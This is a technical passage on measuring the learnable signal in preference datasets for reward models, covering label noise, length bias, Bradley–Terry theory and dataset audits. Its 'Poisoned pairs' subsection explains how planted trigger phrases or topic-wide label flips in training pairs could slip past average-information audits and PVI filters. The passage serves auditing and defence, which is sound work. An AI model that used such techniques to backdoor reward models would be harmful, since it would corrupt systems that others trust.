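Usable information and description length both summarise a whole dataset. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, are concerned with single examples, and they follow the network while it trains. Write $p_{ie}$ for the probability that the network gives to the recorded label of example $i$ after epoch $e$. Over all $E$ epochs, they compute its mean and standard deviation:

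$$m_i = \frac{p_{i1}+\dots+p_{iE}}{E}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(p_{i1}-m_i)^2+\dots+(p_{iE}-m_i)^2}{E}}$$

Swayamdipta and colleagues call the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability", and plot each example as a point on a map. Most examples have high confidence and low variability and are easy to learn. Some have low confidence and low variability and are hard to learn. They call examples with high variability ambiguous, because the network keeps changing its prediction for them.

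The method scores every training example in a single run. PVI needs held-out examples, so scoring a full dataset with it takes several rounds of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two on SNLI and found that PVI closely follows the map's confidence axis. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Swayamdipta and colleagues report an average correlation of at least 0.75 between map scores from runs with different seeds. However, there is no natural way to combine confidence and variability into a total that shows whether one dataset contains more signal than another.

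Confidence has mainly been used to find labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the network, and fitted a simple classifier that used confidence alone to tell flipped labels from intact ones. It made no mistakes on a balanced test set. They then applied the classifier to the original labels and checked a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low-confidence examples can still be useful for training, though. A network trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on an outside test, compared with 86.0% for one trained on the whole dataset.

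The perfect score in the flipping test is partly due to its design. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped labels only in the easy region, where the network had been almost certain of the original label, to avoid flipping labels that were already wrong. Preference datasets may have few pairs that easy. Suppose again that a calibrated reward model gives 70% to one answer in every pair, and that someone flips 5% of the labels at random. The model then gives each recorded label a probability of either 70% or 30%. About a third of all pairs are in the 30% group, but only 11% of that group have a flipped label. The others record the choice of an annotator who was in the minority. Confidence would detect flipped labels with an AUC of 0.70, and further training on the same text would not improve it.

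## What theory says about noisy, biased and poisoned labels

Usable information depends on the model family, the text and the recorded labels, but not on the target judgement, which is the verdict a developer wants the reward model to learn. If two companies buy the same preference dataset, one to build an assistant that gives doctors technical answers and the other to build a tutor that gives children simple ones, a given model family can extract the same number of bits from the labels for both, though the labels may suit only one of them. Buying more labels from the same annotators doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same relation between text and label. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the recorded label the "gold label", a common term in language research that suggests a correct answer, but their algorithm uses whatever label is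 in the dataset.

Random label errors lower usable information, while errors predictable from the text can raise it.

### Random flips

Let $q$ be the probability, given the text, that an annotator prefers answer A. Now suppose that misclicks or a software fault flip each label with probability $e$, whatever the text. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the annotator preferred B and a flip did occur. The probability of a recorded label for A is therefore

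$$q' = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model of noise for preference pairs. Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q'-\tfrac12 = (1-2e)(q-\tfrac12)$, so flips move every probability a fraction $2e$ of the way towards 50%. With 10% flips, 75% becomes 70%. If a calibrated predictor was 75% confident on every pair, its accuracy falls by only five points, but usable information falls by more than a third, from 0.189 to 0.119 bits per pair. Near 50%, the number of bits is roughly proportional to the squared distance from 50%, so flips multiply it by about $(1-2e)^2$, or 0.64 here. Confident predictions lose a larger share of their bits, and a pair whose label was certain goes from 1 bit to 0.531.

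As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, no probability crosses 50%, so the answer that most annotators prefer is still the more likely winner and an ideal predictor still picks it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that choosing the best of several answers requires only the correct order, since any increasing transformation of the true score leads to the same choice. A dataset with many random errors can therefore have little usable information and still lead to the right ranking, given enough pairs.

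A low estimate of learnable signal doesn't show how much noise the labels contain. A recorded probability of 70% may come from a 75–25 split with 10% flips, from unanimous annotators with 30% flips, or from a 70–30 split with no errors. Asking more people about the same pair wouldn't separate these cases, because the recorded votes would split 70–30 in all of them. Asking the same people twice might separate them, since people usually repeat a settled opinion but rarely repeat a misclick.

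Flips can also break the Bradley–Terry rule, under which odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each with 90% probability, the odds of A beating C are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. Flipping 10% of the labels changes the three probabilities to 82%, 82% and 89%. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two predicts 95% for the third, so no set of scores fits all three. The misfit appears only because score gaps vary between pairs. If every gap were the same, dividing all scores by a constant would account for the flips. Most datasets offer no direct check for the misfit because each answer typically appears in a single comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out. The misfit then matters only through the features that the network uses to score many different answers.

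Chowdhury and colleagues correct for the flips in the loss. Write $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair with its recorded label and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over possible flips, the terms for the wrong order cancel, and what remains is the loss on the unflipped label. The correction requires a value for $e$, which Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory and tune by cross-validation in practice. For a policy with $d$ parameters, under simplifying assumptions that include a log-linear form, they bound the error after training on $n$ pairs by a multiple of

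$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To keep this bound constant, a developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% flips, 4 times with 25% and 25 times with 40%. Noise reduces the bits by approximately the same factor, so the two calculations agree. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the square-root-logarithmic trend from the noiseless runs, with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theorem for noisy labels predicts that trend only with more comparisons.

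Real label flips may be lopsided, with more errors in one direction than the other. For example, an annotation tool might record "first" in 20% of the cases where the annotator chose the second answer, but never make the opposite mistake. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, in terms of expected loss, lopsided flips are equivalent to symmetric ones. If the answers are shown in random order, the annotator's choice comes second half the time, so the tool flips 10% of labels on average. A Bradley–Terry model scores each answer without seeing its position, so it can't exploit the pattern. An annotator's bias towards clicking on whichever answer comes first has much the same effect, so it also acts as noise for a reward model.

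### Errors that follow the text

Annotators may also share a preference that has nothing to do with the target. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from assumptions about annotators that help to show the effect of such a preference. In their derivation, each answer has a fixed true score, and an annotator adds a personal error to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, independently for each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

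Suppose now that every annotator also adds $c$ points for each hundred words. Let $\text{len}(y)$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. The probability of preferring A becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(x,A) + c\,\text{len}(A) - r(x,B) - c\,\text{len}(B)\big)$$

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with the score $r + c\,\text{len}$ in place of $r$. The fit is as good as before, and the reward model learns the length bonus as part of quality. A good fit shows that some score explains the labels, but that score may include a taste the annotators share.

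Two imaginary datasets contain the same kind of pairs, in which the longer answer is truly better 60% of the time. In dataset A, the labels mark the truly better answer, except that a random 25% are flipped. In dataset B, the raters ignore quality and pick the longer answer 90% of the time. The example assumes enough data and a model family that can recognise both length and true quality.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
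|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the target | 75% | 58% |
| Best possible held-out accuracy | 75% | 90% |
| Usable information per pair | 0.189 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Pairs that the trained reward model orders correctly | 100% | 60% |

Dataset B has nearly three times as much usable information as dataset A, but a reward model trained on B learns a worse rule. Held-out accuracy also misleadingly ranks B above A, because the held-out labels contain the same bias. The reward model trained on A is better than its training labels because their random errors cancel out, while the one trained on B hardly improves on its labels.

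Adding B to A can make the best predictor less accurate about which answer is better. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of pairs from both, and nothing in the text reveals the source. When the longer answer is better, A's raters choose it 75% of the time and B's choose it 90% of the time, for an average of 82.5%. When the shorter answer is better, they choose the longer one 25% and 90% of the time, for an average of 57.5%. Because the longer answer is more likely to be chosen in both cases, the best predictor always favours it and gets 40% of the true comparisons wrong. Yet the mixture has 0.205 bits of learnable signal per pair, more than A alone. The best predictor ranks both kinds of pair correctly only while B makes up less than about 38% of the mixture.

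### Poisoned pairs

An attacker has even more freedom than a careless rater, because the attacker can choose which pairs to change. Say the attacker puts a rare phrase into one answer in 1% of the pairs and always labels that answer the winner. Once a model has learned the phrase, each of these pairs yields one bit, the maximum. If the dataset yielded 0.12 bits per pair before, the new average is

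$$0.99 \times 0.12 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.129$$

This is a rise of about 0.009 bits, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.013 bits that the earlier calculation gave for 2,000 held-out pairs. It is also slightly below the 0.01 bits that *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) allows for estimation error in its dataset tests. They chose that tolerance for deciding whether a feature carries any information at all, not for detecting poison, but it gives an idea of scale. Their estimate for SHP with T5-base, a small language model, is 0.117 bits, so the starting value is realistic. An auditor who has only the poisoned version has nothing to compare the average with.

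Some attacks leave the average learnable signal unchanged. If an attacker reverses every label on one topic, such as vaccines, a model family that can recognise the topic extracts as many bits as before, but it scores the worse answers higher on that topic only.

Looking at the pointwise usable information (PVI) of individual pairs helps, but a common filter would keep the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues remove training pairs with negative PVI to improve alignment, and the pairs with the planted phrase would have a PVI near one bit. The filter also discards honest votes from annotators who happened to be in the minority. Removing the pairs with the highest PVI would remove the pairs with the phrase, but also every pair in which one answer is plainly better. If the auditor already suspects the phrase, averaging PVI over only the pairs that contain it gives about 1 bit instead of the usual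 0.12, which is hard to miss. A test on the whole dataset that shows the model only which answer contains the phrase yields about 0.01 bits, right at the tolerance.

### What conditioning on a feature can repair

Conditional usable information measures how many bits the text adds once a named feature is known. It corrects the comparison between the imaginary datasets A and B. In A, knowing only which answer is longer yields 0.007 bits, and the rest of the text adds 0.182. In B, length yields all 0.531 bits and the rest of the text adds nothing. An auditor who conditions on length would correctly prefer A.

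*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure to study what the layers of a language model encode beyond a simple baseline, such as the word itself. For the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, subtracting the baseline gave 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech, while conditioning on it gave 0.20, because subtraction penalises a layer for lacking what the baseline already supplies. A preference audit also needs to condition on its baseline, because a small model may read the length of an answer poorly from its text.

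The auditor must name a feature before conditioning on it. If the raters in B had favoured a confident tone unrelated to length, conditioning on length would leave all 0.531 bits in place, and B would again look like the better dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested for length, rare words, profanity and non-English text, but left features that a program can't easily extract, such as humour, to future work. An average over a whole dataset can also hide a feature that matters in one part of it. Word rarity gave only 0.006 bits on SHP as a whole but passed the same test on some specialist forums, including askscience.

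Ethayarajh and colleagues partly solve this for single words. They take a trained model, delete one word wherever it occurs in examples with a given label, and measure how much the loss rises. This requires no retraining, so they can try every word. In CoLA, deleting "book" from ungrammatical sentences raised the loss by 2.74 bits on average, though the word itself is not a sign of bad grammar. The same search on preference pairs could well expose a planted word. It would be less likely to find a tone, or a trigger that depends on two words occurring together.

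Finding a feature doesn't show whether it is an artefact. In the hate speech dataset, the search found that homophobic and racial slurs were the strongest signs of the label "hate speech", as they should be. It also found that variants of a racial slur which Black Americans use among themselves were strong signs of "offensive". Ethayarajh and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings that such datasets are biased, a judgement that relies on knowing how people use the words. Conditioning on a feature can also remove legitimate signal. The 0.007 bits that length yields in dataset A are legitimate, because longer answers there are better slightly more often.

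A correct diagnosis changes the audit but not what a reward model learns from B. The model still learns to favour length until someone changes the data or the training method. Removing the influence of length from B leaves no signal to learn.

### What a Bradley–Terry model recovers

Since labels can be informative about the wrong thing, it helps to know exactly what a reward model learns from them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded data without assuming that true scores exist. Take a prompt and two answers, $y$ and $y'$. Let $a$ be the probability that a random row of the dataset contains them with $y$ as the winner, and $b$ the probability that it contains them with $y'$ as the winner. The dataset then encodes the preference probability

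$$\Pr(y \text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the same two answers appear 100 times and $y$ wins 70 of them, the probability that $y$ wins is 0.7. The collection of these probabilities is called the conditional preference distribution. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't reveal more than this distribution. Like usable information, it contains only what the annotators recorded.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the distribution fits a Bradley–Terry model exactly if, for each prompt, the winner and loser come from two independent draws. (Conversely, for any distribution that fits, some dataset with independent draws has the same preference probabilities.) With $p_+$ for the distribution of winners and $p_-$ for that of losers, the score is

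$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

If winners and losers are drawn independently, an answer scores highly when it is more common among winners than among losers, whatever the reason. This condition holds when a developer takes winners from a strong language model and losers, separately, from a weak one. Suppose the strong model opens 30% of its answers with a friendly greeting and the weak model 10%, and greetings are otherwise unrelated to content. An answer with a greeting then gets $\ln(0.3/0.1) \approx 1.10$ points from this feature, and the same answer without one gets $\ln(0.7/0.9) \approx -0.25$. The greeting adds about 1.35 points, although no person expressed a preference for it. Pukdee and colleagues note that the condition fails when, for example, someone produces the winner by editing the loser.

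When no available Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, training finds the closest one. The training loss is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is constant, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the preference probabilities in the data and the predicted ones, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The usable information of a Bradley–Terry family is therefore the bits available to an ideal predictor minus the smallest average divergence the family can reach. In the example with 10% flips, the gap between the recorded 89% and the predicted 95% contributes to this divergence.

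In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target for both the original and altered preferences. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones.

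### Margin and connectivity

The preceding results assume unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues show that with finite data, accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between its two target scores. The model orders the pair correctly if the error in its learned difference is smaller than the margin.

Connectivity concerns which answers the dataset compares. Take two reward models that disagree about the answers on which a developer will test them. If the training pairs contain comparisons on which the two also disagree, the labels can show which model is better. If they agree on nearly all training pairs, the data can't separate them. For reward models $f$ and $g$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, write $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ for their score gaps on a pair. Connectivity is then the worst case of the ratio

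$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

Their accuracy guarantee, for data that fit the Bradley–Terry model and a family that contains the target, has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda}\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ reflects the complexity of the model class and shrinks as the number of training pairs $n$ grows. Low connectivity makes the subtracted term large. In simulations, low connectivity reliably coincided with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

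Pukdee and colleagues then trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct frozen and trained only a linear final layer. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, with new labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
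| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two datasets that emphasise safety, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its better connectivity to general requests. The comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite lower values on both measures. Still, it shows a limitation of usable information, which describes held-out pairs from the same source. A dataset could score well on it and still contain few comparisons of the kind that matter after deployment.

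### How best-of-N sampling changes the reward

Developers often build pairs by sampling $N$ answers to a prompt, asking a judge to pick the best one and pairing it with another answer. The UltraFeedback recipe that pairs the top-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one is a version of this with $N = 4$. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what score a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs.

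Their cleanest case draws the rejected answer afresh, independently of the $N$ candidates. The independence result then applies, and the learned score is the log of how much more common an answer is among winners than among ordinary samples. Let $F$ be the share of ordinary samples that the judge rates no higher than a given answer. If no single answer is very common, the winners contain it about $N F^{N-1}$ times as often as ordinary samples do, so apart from a constant

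$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y)$$

The score preserves the judge's ranking but not how much better the judge thinks one answer is than another, because it depends on percentile ranks. Answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles have a score gap of $(N-1)\ln 2$, whether the difference in quality is large or trivial. For the same opinion from the judge, the encoded preference for the better answer is 67% with $N=2$, 89% with $N=4$, and above 99.99% with $N=16$.

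The sampling recipe therefore affects how learnable the labels look. In this independent case, the winner is worse than the fresh sample only when the fresh sample is the best of all $N+1$ answers, which has probability $1/(N+1)$. The best possible held-out accuracy is $N/(N+1)$, or 67% with two candidates and 94% with sixteen. An audit would find much more signal in the second dataset, even though both use the same prompts, language model and judge.

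Practical recipes take the rejected answer from the same $N$ candidates as the chosen answer, either at random or by picking the worst. The judge then always prefers the chosen answer, so an unrestricted model can keep lowering its loss by widening every score gap, and no finite score is optimal. For model classes with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the independent case as $N$ grows.

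A larger $N$ widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because more of the winners come from the top of the range and few pairs compare middling answers. In a synthetic experiment, $N=2$ was up to ten percentage points more accurate than $N=8$ with 131,072 pairs, but larger values of $N$ did better when pairs were scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger $N$ also helped with few pairs, and the advantage faded with more data but never reversed. There, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are expensive and a small one when they are cheap.

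They also find that it helps to sample more answers whose quality lies between that of the answers the reward model must tell apart. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding lower-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding higher-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This fits the idea that mediocre answers help the model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

The experiments on UltraFeedback prompts use Skywork-Reward-V2's ranking as the ground truth, so they measure how well a new reward model reproduces an existing one. The theorem likewise guarantees agreement with the judge, whatever criteria the judge uses. If the judge gives longer answers a bonus, the best of sixteen answers will tend to be longer than the best of two, and the new reward model will learn that bonus too.

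## Measurements of public preference datasets

### How SHP became learnable

The creators of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) started with the obvious rule that if two Reddit comments answer the same post, people prefer the one with the higher score. They estimated that the labels in this first version contained no usable information for either of two model families, T5 from Google and Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. Kawin Ethayarajh, one of the creators, describes this result in *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a forum thread on Hugging Face, which hosts the data.

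Values that average zero can still vary, so the team plotted the pointwise usable information (PVI) of the pairs. In all the pairs with high PVI, the higher-scoring comment was also the later one. The team attributed this to early comments having more time to collect votes, and kept only the pairs in which the later comment scored higher. With T5-XL (about 3 billion parameters), the remaining labels have about as much usable information as those in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

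An invented example shows how the same votes can look like noise or signal. Suppose the earlier comment wins in 80% of pairs regardless of content. In the other 20%, votes depend on the text, and a model given the text can pick the winner 75% of the time. The text doesn't indicate which comment came first. Over all pairs, the model then picks the winner only 55% of the time, which corresponds to 0.007 bits per pair. Most estimates could not distinguish this from zero. Giving the model the posting times as well raises the total to 0.55 bits, nearly all of them from the times. If the team keeps only the 10% of pairs in which the later comment won, the model picks the winner 75% of the time, and the text alone provides 0.189 bits per pair.

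Posting time affects the votes equally throughout. A confounder's effect looks like signal if the model has access to the confounder, and like label noise otherwise. The estimate of zero for the raw Reddit data therefore didn't show that voters had ignored the text, and an estimate of 0.55 bits wouldn't have shown that they had read it carefully.

Because of the filter, the later comment in an SHP pair always wins (apart from ties in posting time). The data files include the posting times, so a developer who fed whole rows to a model would measure close to one bit per pair. The wording of some comments may also reveal their timing, for example by referring to what others have already said, and a reward model could learn to favour such phrases. Conditioning on posting time can't test for this, because nothing remains to predict once the time is known. A better test would be to train a model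 on unfiltered pairs to guess from the text which comment came later.

Stanford's dataset card gives the selection rule backwards. As written, the rule requires the preferred comment to be no later than the other, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this error. The card's own explanation of the method contradicts the rule, as does the data field that records how many seconds after the losing comment the winner appeared. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset by following the rule literally would collect the pairs that the team discarded.

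Ethayarajh's account is a short forum reply without error bars, so "zero" may well mean "too small to measure". But the explanation is plausible, and others could check it using only comments, scores and times. Besides posting time, the current score also influences Reddit votes. According to Stanford's card, users can see this score when they vote, and a high score attracts further approval. A lucky early vote may therefore grow into a large lead, which adds noise for a reward model that reads only the text.

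### Ten tests for a feature

T5 had no access to posting times, but it does have access to the length of an answer. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues propose ten tests of how a feature like length relates to the rest of the signal. Here $Z$ is the feature and $X_{-Z}$ is the text with the feature removed. The ten tests come from five measurements, each with one test that passes above the tolerance of 0.01 bits and one that passes below it.

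| Measurement | Meaning | Passes above 0.01 bits | Passes below 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)$ | Bits in the whole text | Viability | Unviability |
| $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y)$ | Bits in the feature alone | Applicability | Inapplicability |
| $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X_{-Z}\to Y)$ | Bits in the text without the feature | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity |
| $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid Z)$ | Bits the text adds once the feature is known | Insufficiency | Sufficiency |
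| $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid X_{-Z})$ | Bits the full text adds to the text without the feature | Necessity | Redundancy |

The auditor chooses tests based on how they think a feature should affect preferences in a healthy dataset. An auditor who thinks length shouldn't matter would run the inapplicability test on it. If they think swear words should count against an answer but shouldn't alone determine which answer is preferred, they would run the applicability and insufficiency tests.

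Exclusivity is stricter than sufficiency. Suppose that length predicts the labels as well as the full text does, and that longer answers also contain more bullet points. Length is then sufficient but not exclusive, because a model without access to length can still use the number of bullet points to predict the labels. Necessity is similarly stricter than applicability, because a feature can be informative even if the rest of the text provides the same information.

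Zhang and colleagues first checked the tests on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Researchers already knew that the words shared by the two sentences in a pair give away part of the answer. These words alone provided 0.289 of the 0.969 bits that T5-base could use.

### How much of the signal is length

For preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues used the difference in word count between the two answers as the feature. To remove it, they repeated the shorter answer until it was as long as the other. All their length estimates use T5-base. They ran the full set of measurements on SHP and two of them on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

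| Bits per pair | SHP | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.117 | not reported |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Text, once length is known | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text with answers padded to equal length | 0.031 | not reported |
| Full text, once the padded text is known | 0.073 | not reported |

On SHP, length alone yields 0.066 bits, more than half the 0.117 bits that the full text yields. A calibrated predictor can be right on at most about 65% of pairs with 0.066 bits and at most about 70% with 0.117 bits, so reading the comments seems to improve accuracy only modestly over comparing their lengths. Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual pairs and found that length alone was right more often when the difference in length was large. In the pairs where it was right, the text tended to add almost nothing.

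The bits from length and the bits beyond length add up to 0.135, more than the 0.117 bits in the whole text. To see why, write out the two definitions and add them. The term for the entropy given the length cancels:

$$\big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)\big]+\big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z, X)\big]=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z,X)$$

The right-hand side is the usable information in the text combined with an explicit statement of the length difference. An observer with unlimited computing power would get the same information from the text alone, because it could count the words. T5-base may count words badly, which would explain why stating the length difference adds 0.018 bits of usable information.

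The excess may also be an estimation error. By the same algebra, the two parts for the padded text, 0.031 and 0.073 bits, should add up to the usable information in the padded and original texts together. Their sum is 0.104 bits, but the true total can't be less than the usable information in the original text alone, estimated at 0.117 bits, because the model can ignore the padded copy. The estimates must therefore have a combined error of at least 0.013 bits, nearly as much as the excess of 0.018. This error is also larger than the tolerance of 0.01 bits, so passing or failing a test by a few thousandths of a bit means little. The main result for length is well outside this margin.

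Padding is a rather crude way to remove length. Repetition marks the answer that was originally shorter, so a model can still use it to identify the longer one. It also makes the text unlike T5-base's usual input. The 0.031 bits could therefore overstate or understate the information in the comments apart from their length. The 0.069 bits are easier to interpret because the text stays intact.

In HH-RLHF, the text and the stated length together yield 0.116 bits. Length alone provides about a third of this, compared with about half in SHP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artefact is more common in web data than in data from crowdworkers, but this is only a guess because they compared one dataset of each kind. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the answers (people in SHP, language models in HH-RLHF) and in what a vote means. It is also unclear whether length is an artefact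 at all, particularly on a forum such as askhistorians, where readers expect explanations with citations.

### Profanity, and a doubtful number for UltraFeedback

Zhang and colleagues used a list of 1,383 profane words to test how much profanity alone reveals about the label in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The profane words in the two answers gave T5-base some information about the label, but less than the full text did. They consider this desirable because a dataset in which profanity was uninformative would probably be missing an important kind of harmful speech. If profanity had been enough to predict the label, a reward model trained on the dataset might have given a high score to politely worded instructions for poisoning someone.

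Zhang and colleagues report a much lower number, 0.0247 bits, for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. It is unclear which of their two tasks this number is for, because they don't specify the task where they report it. In the first task, the model reads both answers and predicts which one won. In the second, it produces the preferred answer word by word, and the estimate is an average over the tokens (words or parts of words) of that answer.

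If the figure is for the first task, T5-base could hardly predict GPT-4's choices, and a calibrated predictor with so few bits would be right on at most 59% of pairs. If it is for the second, it measures how much the input helps in guessing the words of a good answer, not the signal in the labels, and can't be compared with the 0.117 bits for SHP. The first reading seems more likely, because Zhang and colleagues later describe UltraFeedback's preferences as hard to learn when explaining why filtering it by PVI brought little benefit. Until the task is confirmed, it would be unwise to rank UltraFeedback against the other datasets by this number.

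In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid the English words in UltraFeedback and found that T5-base could extract 0.0003 bits of signal from the rest. They infer that the dataset is in effect monolingual and that developers can drop some of the non-English data. But T5-base learned mostly from English text, and a model that handles Chinese or Spanish well might extract signal from the same pairs. The result therefore justifies dropping them only for a model with T5-base's limitations.

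### What larger models find

T5-base dates from 2019 and has about 220 million parameters. Researchers rarely report results for newer reward models in bits, but they do report accuracy and AUC, which can be roughly converted to bits. For SHP, Stanford's card gives an expected test accuracy of 72–73% for FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on examples short enough to fit its input limit. If the model is calibrated, this accuracy implies at least 0.145 to 0.16 bits, somewhat more than the T5-base estimate. Accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% across forums.

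Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven preference datasets. As a benchmark for their own method, they fine-tuned reward models from Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024. These models reached an average AUC of 0.766 over five datasets. The AUC counts pairs that answer A won as positive cases, so it equals accuracy if the model is equally confident on every pair and is usually higher otherwise. The preprint (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists the AUC for each dataset.

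To turn an AUC into bits, one needs an assumption about how the model's confidence varies. Suppose that the model is calibrated and that its score gap $r_A-r_B$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ among the pairs that A won, and likewise among those that A lost. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)$$

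and numerical integration gives the bits.

| Dataset | AUC of the reward model | Approximate bits per pair |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.11 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.12 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.17 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.20 |
| Reddit (second version of SHP) | 0.833 | 0.27 |

As a rough check, the assumption predicts 70% accuracy on Community Alignment, a dataset of answers to prompts about values and everyday advice, and Movva and colleagues report 68.6%. Even so, the last column is reliable only to an order of magnitude. All five datasets lie between 0.1 and 0.3 bits, so most of the uncertainty about each label remains after a fairly modern model has processed the text.

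The high value for Reddit is partly due to selection. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and according to Stanford's card, strong preferences are easier to predict. Dropping weak preferences can raise the measured signal of almost any dataset without making any label more correct.

Larger reward models seem to gain little accuracy. On Community Alignment, the best reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 68.7%, 0.1 points more than the best 3-billion-parameter model. Stanford's two public preference models, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters, score 72.0% and 72.8% on the model card's test data. These comparisons don't rule out further signal in the labels. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions,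 on which a more capable model would probably gain most.

Researchers have measured HH-RLHF more often than most datasets, and their results differ. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared ten models on it, from a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia to the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model. With text alone, the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. The best model, a DeBERTa reward model with about 435 million parameters, beat two models about fifteen times its size. Llama-3.2-3B's 0.789 is higher than all ten, but the two studies used different test pairs and training settings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the model.

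Oprea and Bâra then gave each model four extra features of the answer: its length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The AUC of the DeBERTa model rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Added alone, toxicity helped most (0.80) and refusal least (0.76). All four features can in principle be computed from the text, so they would add nothing for an ideal observer. They can still make information more usable to a small model, as a stated length may have done for T5-base. A toxicity score also typically comes from a separate model with its own training data, so adding it enlarges the model family. However, a gain of 0.10 is large for such simple additions, and other groups should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 0.84 as the learnable signal in HH-RLHF.

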